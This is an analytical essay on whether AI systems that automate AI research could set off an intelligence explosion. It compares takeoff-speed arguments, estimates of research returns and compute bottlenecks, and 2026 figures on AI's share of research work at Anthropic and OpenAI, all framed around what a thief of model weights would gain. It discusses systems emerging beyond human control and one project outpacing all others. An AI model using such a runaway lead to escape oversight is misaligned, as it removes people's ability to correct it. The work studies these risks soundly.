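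The nearest real case Hanson knows of is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. Few groups have ever been so far ahead, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users, and a project that works in secret cuts itself off from that community.

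Hanson also said that the winner's lead in such a contest grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks if competitors share standards and can find out what the others are doing, which he calls "info leaks". He thinks information became much leakier over history, and that this is the main reason farming and industry produced less lopsided winners than the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated every other. He considers this good news because leaks, though they defeat a policy of withholding, protect against one project dominating everyone else.

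Yudkowsky replied that the important variable is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. In his view, Engelbart failed because his loop was weak, since a mouse can help an inventor but cannot invent anything itself. Hanson answered that he did not see why AI systems would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. Later evidence counts against this answer. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Hanson's expectation that there would be many builders has held up better, since several companies now use their own models in this way.

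In his 2013 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that one project would get far ahead of the others if the leading projects were few and secretive, their systems were too different to exchange improvements, and one of them found a basic algorithm that nobody else had. He compared this with human ancestors, who left chimpanzees behind because their genetic improvements could not spread to other species. By contrast, China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced. Yudkowsky thought that if AI projects, like separate species, could not share improvements, a lead of seven days could grow into a gap large enough for the leader to shut its competitors down. He still leaned towards that outcome, but he conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and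 that this had moved him significantly towards taking Hanson's alternative seriously.

### The slightly worse version

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, also concludes that the change would be gradual, but for a different reason. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse self-improver before anyone builds a good one. The worse version would already speed up research, transform the economy and provide almost as much military capability as the better one. The better system would therefore arrive in a world that was already changing quickly, and it would have less of an advantage over what already existed.

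Christiano's "slow takeoff" is slow only by comparison with a fast one. *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines it as a world economy that doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At a more familiar 3%, doubling takes about 23 years. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "fast" for one lasting minutes to days, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff may have very different futures in mind. *Takeoff speeds* includes the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress", because weaker systems would start to speed things up earlier.

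When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in writing in 2021, Yudkowsky expected fairly ordinary economic growth and then a sudden end, without a long period of spectacular growth in between. Christiano thinks they disagree mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI, which should make the disagreement testable. But economic output is a poor test. As *A slow takeoff might still look fast* explains, AI could progress gradually while remaining too small a part of the economy to show up in total output. Suppose the part driven by AI starts at 1% of output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year and 83% in the second, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

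The more serious difficulty for Christiano is that a system "slightly worse" at every stage of the five-stage project is much worse at finishing the whole project alone. His argument is strongest where people can use an imperfect system profitably, as AI companies do now. It applies less to the final step, when the system can work without people.

Gradual progress can also be very quick. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports researcher Tom Davidson's 2023 forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems will follow within another year. The post compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but too steep to survive.

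### Surroundings and friction

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for building neural networks, doubts that AI self-improvement would become a runaway process at all, whether suddenly or gradually. In his essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain relies on a body, other people, and a culture of books, tools and institutions. If only the brain improved, something else would soon limit what it could achieve.

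Chollet adds that systems which use their gains to improve themselves already exist and do not explode. In science, for example, discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists. He thinks science has still advanced at a roughly steady pace, despite enormous growth in the number of scientists, because further progress keeps getting harder. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) cites him among the critics who expect constraints or diminishing returns to prevent the rapid emergence of systems beyond human control. The essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement in current AI is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

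The point about surroundings is a strong objection to the old picture of a lone program in a basement, but a weaker one to self-improvement at an AI company, which supplies its models with code, data, chips and staff, and can use the models to improve much of that. The example of science supports Chollet's claim that problems get harder, which nearly everyone in this debate accepts. But it does not show that automated research would slow down too, because no discovery has let a laboratory make thousands of copies of its best scientist. Rising difficulty alone does not settle whether λ/β is above 1.

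### Growth spurts

Work from 2026 suggests that there may not be a single threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at some parts of model development than at others, and that this will produce temporary growth spurts.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process twice as efficient cuts the total computing by a quarter, and making it ten times as efficient cuts the total by 45%. Even if it needed no computing at all, the other process would still use half the original total, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress might at first satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration and then stall, unless AI also begins to help with the other process. Some processes also have little room to improve. If the programs that run a model's arithmetic already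 use 50% of a chip's capacity, they can become at most twice as efficient.

*The Low Hanging Fruit of AI Self Improvement*, a forum post, similarly describes self-improvement as a series of S-shaped curves, one for each kind of research work. Simple systems can help with the early kinds, but the later ones need more intelligence. Within each kind, AI is at first too weak to help much, then each unit of intelligence put in yields more than one unit, and finally the improvements run out. If the curves overlap closely, one spurt leads into the next and the process looks like an explosion. If there are gaps, people have to advance the work themselves until the next curve begins.

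Spurts could also be confined to the narrow abilities that drive self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues expect them mainly where it is easy to check whether an answer is right, as in optimizing code, and less in designing new architectures. The same systems might solve old problems in mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields. A narrow system optimizing only for benchmark scores might still discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

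This matters for safety because a system that is brilliant only at improving AI can still be stopped. Participants at a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagreed about how long a system would stay that narrow. Some thought it self-evident that a system good enough to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks. Others expected each new field to require costly data and adaptation. In the workshop's report, Toner and colleagues say the answer depends largely on how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and on whether it can replace slow trial and error with simulations or automated experiments. If it cannot, there may be a period when AI research is highly automated and the outside world has time to respond. The essay *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that some barriers to wider effects may be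 structural, and better models may not remove them.

### What researchers expect

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

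Most participants expected the ability to arrive gradually. Seventeen described a progression in which AI systems first help with programming, then handle parts of a research project, and finally run the whole cycle. One company researcher complained of an "all or nothing view" in which nobody is doing this today and then one day somebody gets it working. Another company researcher did expect a threshold, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate and rank its own answers. Past that point, human time would no longer be a constraint. These two views can be reconciled, since AI systems could get steadily better at helping with programming for years while still lacking the ability to judge results. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from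 bad ones.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. The company researchers have seen the newest systems first-hand, but they also chose to work at companies that are betting on this outcome and have investors to impress.

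The study is better evidence of the reasons people give than of how many experts hold each view. Of the 182 researchers the team invited, 25 (about one in seven) agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts and recommendations. One person developed the categories, and an AI system sorted the participants' positions into some of them. The interviews also predate the models of 2026.

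The CSET workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. Its report describes four ways in which automation might go:

- AI does a growing share of the research, the gains compound, and progress explodes.
- AI does a growing share, but the results are too small to keep the process going, and progress fizzles out.
- AI speeds up some tasks, while the tasks it cannot do hold back the whole.
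- AI takes over existing tasks, but progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do.

Participants with strong opinions tended to expect either rapid progress to very advanced systems or a plateau well before that. Toner and colleagues doubt that new evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, those who expect a plateau see a limit to its general intelligence, while those who expect rapid progress think the model will catch up once someone fixes the poor software, which they expect to happen soon. When AI takes over more research tasks, those who expect rapid progress see acceleration, while those who expect a plateau think AI is running out of easy tasks and will then meet another obstacle.

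The evidence so far suggests that AI is approaching the threshold gradually. At the time of the workshop, several companies were already using AI in their research, and each generation of models could do tasks that the last one could not. The case for a sudden arrival relies mostly on arguments from evolution and on reasoning about a mind that works alone. The final stage of a gradual approach could still be quick, because human speed limits progress until the last tasks are automated.

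### What a thief would gain

If Yudkowsky is right about a narrow border, the value of a stolen copy depends almost entirely on when the theft happens. A copy taken just after the breakthrough is the only system of its kind outside the developer's control, while one taken just before it is one more AI model. The developer might not know which one it has lost. Yudkowsky worries that an incautious group could take a promising design and run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power, which might be enough to set off an intelligence explosion that the original hardware could not.

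If Hanson and Christiano are right, rivals already have something close to the stolen system, and the thief gains only the difference between the two. Withholding would then soon fail even without a theft. Three of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed argued that companies could not keep such an advantage anyway, because of staff changing jobs, espionage and parallel discovery.

However, as Ord pointed out, recursive self-improvement would turn a lead of a few months into a wider gap in ability. If the leading system's research output grows tenfold a year, a rival three months behind has a little over half the leader's output. If it grows a thousandfold a year, the rival has less than a fifth. A theft late in a gradual process could therefore decide who leads, even if no system made a sudden jump.

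If growth comes in spurts, a thief who copies a model early in a spurt can collect most of its gains, while one who copies it near the end gets a model that is about to stall and needs researchers who can work on whatever is holding it back. If AI research keeps creating tasks that only people can do, or if Chollet is right about surroundings, the thief also has to replace the developer's staff and laboratory.

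A gradual threshold makes any single leak less important, but it doesn't make the world safer. When many groups hold nearly the same system, one more holder changes little. The outcome then depends on the least careful group, which may have developed its system without stealing it.

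## What limits the feedback loop and how fast it could run

A stolen self-improving system would be worth most if its feedback loop ran fast and for a long time. Chan and colleagues list four things that could slow the loop, though the evidence on all four is thin: ideas that get harder to find, shortages of compute and data, tasks that AI systems cannot do, and steps, such as training runs, that are slow no matter who carries them out.

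### Diminishing returns

Once AI systems do all the research, progress accelerates only if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Economists usually estimate r from historical data. If research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article by Ho and Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI, estimates r for three fields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields, but the 90% intervals are wide. The interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1.

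One difficulty in estimating r is counting the researchers. Ho and Whitfill counted the different people who had published in a field. A narrow definition of the field leaves out people in neighboring fields whose ideas it borrows, and a broad one includes people who contributed nothing. This distorts r when the number of counted authors grows at a different rate from the number of people who produced the gains. If efficiency rises tenfold while the number of authors rises fivefold, r is log 10 / log 5, or 1.43. But if the workforce that produced those gains grew twentyfold, r is only 0.77.

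Growing compute is probably a bigger problem. Hardware multiplied throughout the period that these estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, or been possible only with them. Chan and colleagues warn that this would bias r upward, and that its true value with fixed hardware would be lower. The high estimate of λ hints at this bias. Averaged over the three fields, the estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas growth models normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way.

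The choice of efficiency measure can also decide the answer. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, including compute, has roughly tripled every year, and they collect several estimates of how fast efficiency has risen. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data, while others cover the whole development process. Dividing each by the growth in effort gives very different values of r:

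| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r if effort triples every year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small scale) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.10 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, so their own r is about 1.

Most estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how much it takes to run one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore relies mainly on inference efficiency. Because the inference data come from a small set of open models, it also includes three estimates from training. Combining these suggests that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. That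 puts r at 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also cites a separate estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

The true value of r could be higher than these figures, because most of them leave out improvements made after pretraining and improvements to the software that lets a model use tools. They also treat a smarter AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If no crowd of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making the systems smarter is worth more than the formula implies.

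The estimates cluster a little above 1, but values well below 1 remain possible. Ho and Whitfill think the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and want experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A much cheaper substitute is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

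### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need hardware to test their ideas, and in a software-driven explosion the amount of hardware stays fixed. If extra thought can make up for missing experiments, r > 1 is still the condition for progress to accelerate. If it can't, extra AI labour soon stops helping, and progress accelerates only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which hardly anyone expects.

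*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses spending data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024, to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. This is the percentage by which a company's ratio of compute to labour rises when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour can replace each other, but if it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits how much the other can contribute.

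Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and the companies bought so much more of it that wages became a smaller share of their spending. This gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour and compute look like good substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, and those became more expensive as the runs grew. When Whitfill and Wu measured the input that way, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so no amount of extra AI labour would help without more experiments.

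The data are not enough to tell which version is right. The first uses better figures, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and doing so changed it completely. Both versions also assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second result could be badly wrong, because the assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance.

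More efficient algorithms do not remove this bottleneck by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier training runs by the same factor. If a company uses the saved compute to train a more capable model, the experiments it needs become more demanding too. Smaller experiments are a better solution. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same hardware can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models in some cases. But a fixed ability to extrapolate brings only a one-off gain, so AI systems would have to keep getting better at it for the gains to continue.

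Even a real bottleneck could leave room for a large speed-up. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is about 0.83, which makes them mild complements. Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. Most of that speed-up would be hard to reach, because even a tenfold speed-up takes about 800 times as much labour if labour and compute have equal weight in the formula. History is also some evidence against a very tight bottleneck, because the ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. That argument is weaker if research depends on frontier-sized experiments, since those have grown too.

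In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) take a middle position. They set the elasticity at exactly 1, so scarce compute lowers r but imposes no ceiling. The effective r is the original r multiplied by labour's weight in research. If r would be 1.39 without a compute shortage, as Ho and Whitfill's averages imply, it falls below 1 once labour's weight drops below about 72%. A moderate dependence on experiments could therefore make progress slow down instead of accelerate.

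### Methods that pay off only at scale

Fixed hardware could also slow progress by making some of the best new ideas useless. Ho et al. (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) investigated where those gains came from. The researchers took a small modern model, removed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance.

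The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. They judged that other innovations, taken from published studies, added less than another factor of ten. At small scale, they could therefore explain less than a 100-fold gain out of the supposed 22,000-fold.

Much of the rest seems to come from methods whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The most important is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain in efficiency. The transformer contributed 352-fold and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7-fold, which together make up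 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The largest transformer they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figures depend on a long extrapolation.

If this is right, part of what looks like a steady flow of ideas was a few ideas whose benefits grew as companies roughly quadrupled the compute they used for notable models each year. With hardware held fixed, those benefits would stop growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which AI capability equals compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or compute, whichever is smaller. If both are at 100, raising algorithm quality to 1,000 doesn't increase capability unless compute also increases.

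They also offer a less discouraging explanation. Companies that expect to have far more compute next year have little reason to look for methods other than those that suit large runs. Automated researchers with a fixed set of chips would look for methods that suit those chips. The number of such methods is unknown because nobody has had much reason to look for them.

### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also find it hard to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are. AI companies have partly avoided both problems by letting models practise on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts and learns from those that succeed.

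AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it got faster. Biology suits it much less, because its feedback comes from slow, noisy experiments. A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit what a self-improving system can do outside computing than to stop the loop itself. It could still limit the loop, however. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and some of that progress, such as filtering bad text out of the training set, can happen only once.

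### Tasks that only people can do

In the simplest models, software quality is a single number, and enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead uses two numbers, capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do at all, and efficiency is how much work they do on those tasks per unit of compute.

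An explosion needs AI systems both to become cheaper to run and to learn new tasks quickly enough. If they become cheaper but learn no new tasks, the remaining human work limits progress. If they learn new tasks without becoming cheaper, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more jobs. Research never has to become fully automated, as long as the human share keeps shrinking fast. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks can substitute for one another, halving the human share raises the ceiling on research output nearly sixfold, because people can concentrate on the tasks that are left.

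He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to software and the rest to compute. From these figures he estimates returns to capability of 3.45, well above the 1 that an explosion requires, although the 95% range is 0.60 to 8.22.

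Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He says this is not a probability, since it only reflects the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, which is a firmer result. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore seem to be less of an obstacle than the slow growth of AI labour. But METR's tasks may not resemble the parts of research that are hardest to automate, such as choosing which problem to work on, and a long test task is not necessarily hard in the same way. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the 49% does not reflect the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu.

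### Long training runs

A new training method is useful only once a model has been trained with it, and a large training run can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that progress could still accelerate, because more efficient algorithms can shorten training runs and experiments. Developers can also keep improving an existing model after pretraining instead of starting again.

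Both remedies have a drawback. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, the company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but it cannot get the full benefit of both. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which some of the gains go into shorter runs, and their broad conclusion still held. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far such workarounds can go.

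### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages to estimate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. The growth rate of software quality A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), where λ − β = 1.40 − 1.01 = 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before (1/1.31).

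For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A must double log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 times, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, because software improvements have recently been doubling training efficiency at about that pace. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. The total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then the software is 512 times as good as it was at the start, and progress that would have taken a year at the original pace takes about five weeks.

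The result is very sensitive to r. The table keeps λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies only how fast ideas get harder to find.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.89 | 63% | 11 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.20 | 85% | 27 months |
| 1.07 | 94% | 5½ years |
| 1.00 | 100% | Never |
| 0.80 | 127% | Never |

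With r at 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, progress technically explodes, but slowly enough for a government to hold an election and change its policy before the tenfold mark. With r at 0.8, the first 17 or 18 months bring three doublings instead of nine, and progress has by then slowed to slightly less than half its original rate. All these cases are well within the published ranges.

The time needed for a tenfold speed-up also depends on other inputs. It is about 28 months if λ is 0.8 and r is still 1.39, and about 29 months if efficiency starts by tripling every year, so that the first doubling takes 7.6 months. Long training runs are another problem, because from the third doubling onwards each doubling is supposed to take less time than a three-month run, and the ninth is supposed to take about 15 days.

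The estimate is too slow in one respect, because it starts from today's pace. Replacing a company's researchers with a huge automated workforce would probably cause an immediate jump in that pace. Davidson and Houlden include the jump by imagining a system that can replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guess, from surveys of researchers and some rough models, that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Their r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

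They estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Since they attribute only half of recent progress to software, three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. They conclude broadly that AI progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been, and possibly ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works.

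In Chan and colleagues' calculation, all of the speed comes from the feedback loop, so the result depends entirely on r, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's, much of the speed comes from the initial jump, which would happen even if r were slightly below 1.

### Why growth would not reach infinity

If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The equation implies that software would then be infinitely good. Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes this will happen, and he shows that the equation gives this result because it leaves out how long one trip around the loop takes.

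The generation time, as he calls it, is the time from a better AI system to the still better system it helps to build. The standard equations treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain instantly starts producing further gains, but real gains arrive in steps. Suppose a system's rate of improvement is the square of its ability, and ability starts at 1. In the continuous version, ability reaches infinity after one year. If the gains take effect only once a year, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, more than 3 million. Ability still soon outgrows any exponential, but it is always finite.

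The same is true of any loop with a shortest possible generation time, however large the gain from each trip. Only finitely many trips fit into a given period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if infinitely many trips fit in before then, so the generation time must shrink towards zero, and fast enough that the total time stays finite. If successive trips take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time still grows without limit. If the first trip takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. Even the same small gain on every trip would then add up to infinity by the end of the second year.

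In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a feedback loop in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord finds it highly unlikely that real generation times could keep falling like this. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better pretraining method takes months. A system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but these rewrites would soon stop producing improvements if the model stayed the same.

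He expects progress in an explosion to speed up at first, as machines replace people and the generation time falls. When the generation time could fall no further, growth would settle into a steady exponential, much faster than today's, and would finally level off as the software approached some limit.

This result offers only limited reassurance, because the single-leak argument doesn't depend on infinite growth. A system that improved a thousandfold in a year could still leave everyone else behind. Ord's argument does provide a quantity to measure, the generation time. If it stays at several months, outsiders have at least that long between generations. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report this time.

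### Delay and exhaustion

Burtsev reaches a related conclusion about speed. When his reproduction number, R_AI, is above 1, more money, staff or compute makes the effect of a small improvement grow faster, but only up to a limit of

ln(R_AI) / τ,

where τ (tau) is the delay before an improvement returns as greater research ability. Put simply, an advantage cannot grow by more than a factor of R_AI per trip, and the delay determines how many trips fit into a year. With R_AI at 1.2 and a delay of six months, it grows by at most 1.2², or 1.44, a year, and takes more than six years to grow tenfold. With a delay of one month, tenfold growth takes just over a year. A company in a hurry would therefore gain more from shortening its development cycle than from hiring, once research is already moving fast.

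He also shows how an acceleration can end without anyone stopping it. Suppose a given approach to AI has a finite stock of discoveries. As the system nears the end of the stock, each further step gets harder without limit, while the help it gets from AI stays bounded, so R_AI must fall below 1. In one of his illustrative simulations, the feedback cuts the time from general intelligence to superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months, but the acceleration still ends as the stock runs low. The ability gained along the way remains, so a short acceleration can leave a lasting lead. A new approach to AI could also supply a fresh stock of discoveries and start another acceleration.

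How long an acceleration would last depends mainly on how much better software can get, and estimates are little more than guesses. Davidson and Houlden think training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, and that further gains are possible. Their final range is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they describe as a massive uncertainty.

In their model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from their median of 1.2, r drops below 1 after about three doublings if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, and after about nine if it is 16. Software keeps improving after that, but more and more slowly. Starting from 1.89, the acceleration lasts for roughly 9 to 25 doublings. A lower starting r therefore makes the acceleration both slower and shorter.

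Davidson and Houlden cite two researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude. The effective compute behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so one order of magnitude equals about a year of progress at that pace. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a rival that missed the whole acceleration would end up about a year behind. If software instead reached the limits that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible, the rival would be 6 to 16 years behind.

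## How close AI systems were to the threshold in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were speeding up research at the companies that build them, but the best public estimate was that this feedback had little more than half the strength needed to sustain an acceleration. That estimate depends on a staff survey and several guesses. The feedback was also getting stronger. Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which decide how much of it to publish.

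### Code and delegated work

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic launched Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs by itself. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

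Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a long program may do no more than a short one. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Faster coding also shifted the delay to code review, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

In September Anthropic tried to measure research work more directly. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work at level 4 rose from 1% to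 26% between March and August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that more than 90% of the work had reached at least level 3 and none had reached level 5.

The index measures how much work people delegate rather than how much faster the research goes. If 26% of the work no longer took any human time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much (1/0.74). The real gain from that 26% would be smaller because supervision takes time, though AI also helps with the rest of the work. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

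OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use AI agents, which are models that work through multi-step tasks using tools. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time in total than humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

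Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that spends eight hours stuck on a bug is counted as working a full day. Researchers were also running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had grown too. A more telling sign may be that researchers were asking one another for help less often. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

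OpenAI believes it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern still needs a lot of direction. In the preceding six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' output.

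### Tests of research ability

The most striking results come from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and tries to speed it up as much as it can. The faster version must still pass the tests that show the code works correctly. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

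Anthropic warns against reading this as a speed-up of real training, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code that trains a leading model. The test also sets the goal in advance, so it doesn't measure whether the model would have found the right thing to optimise.

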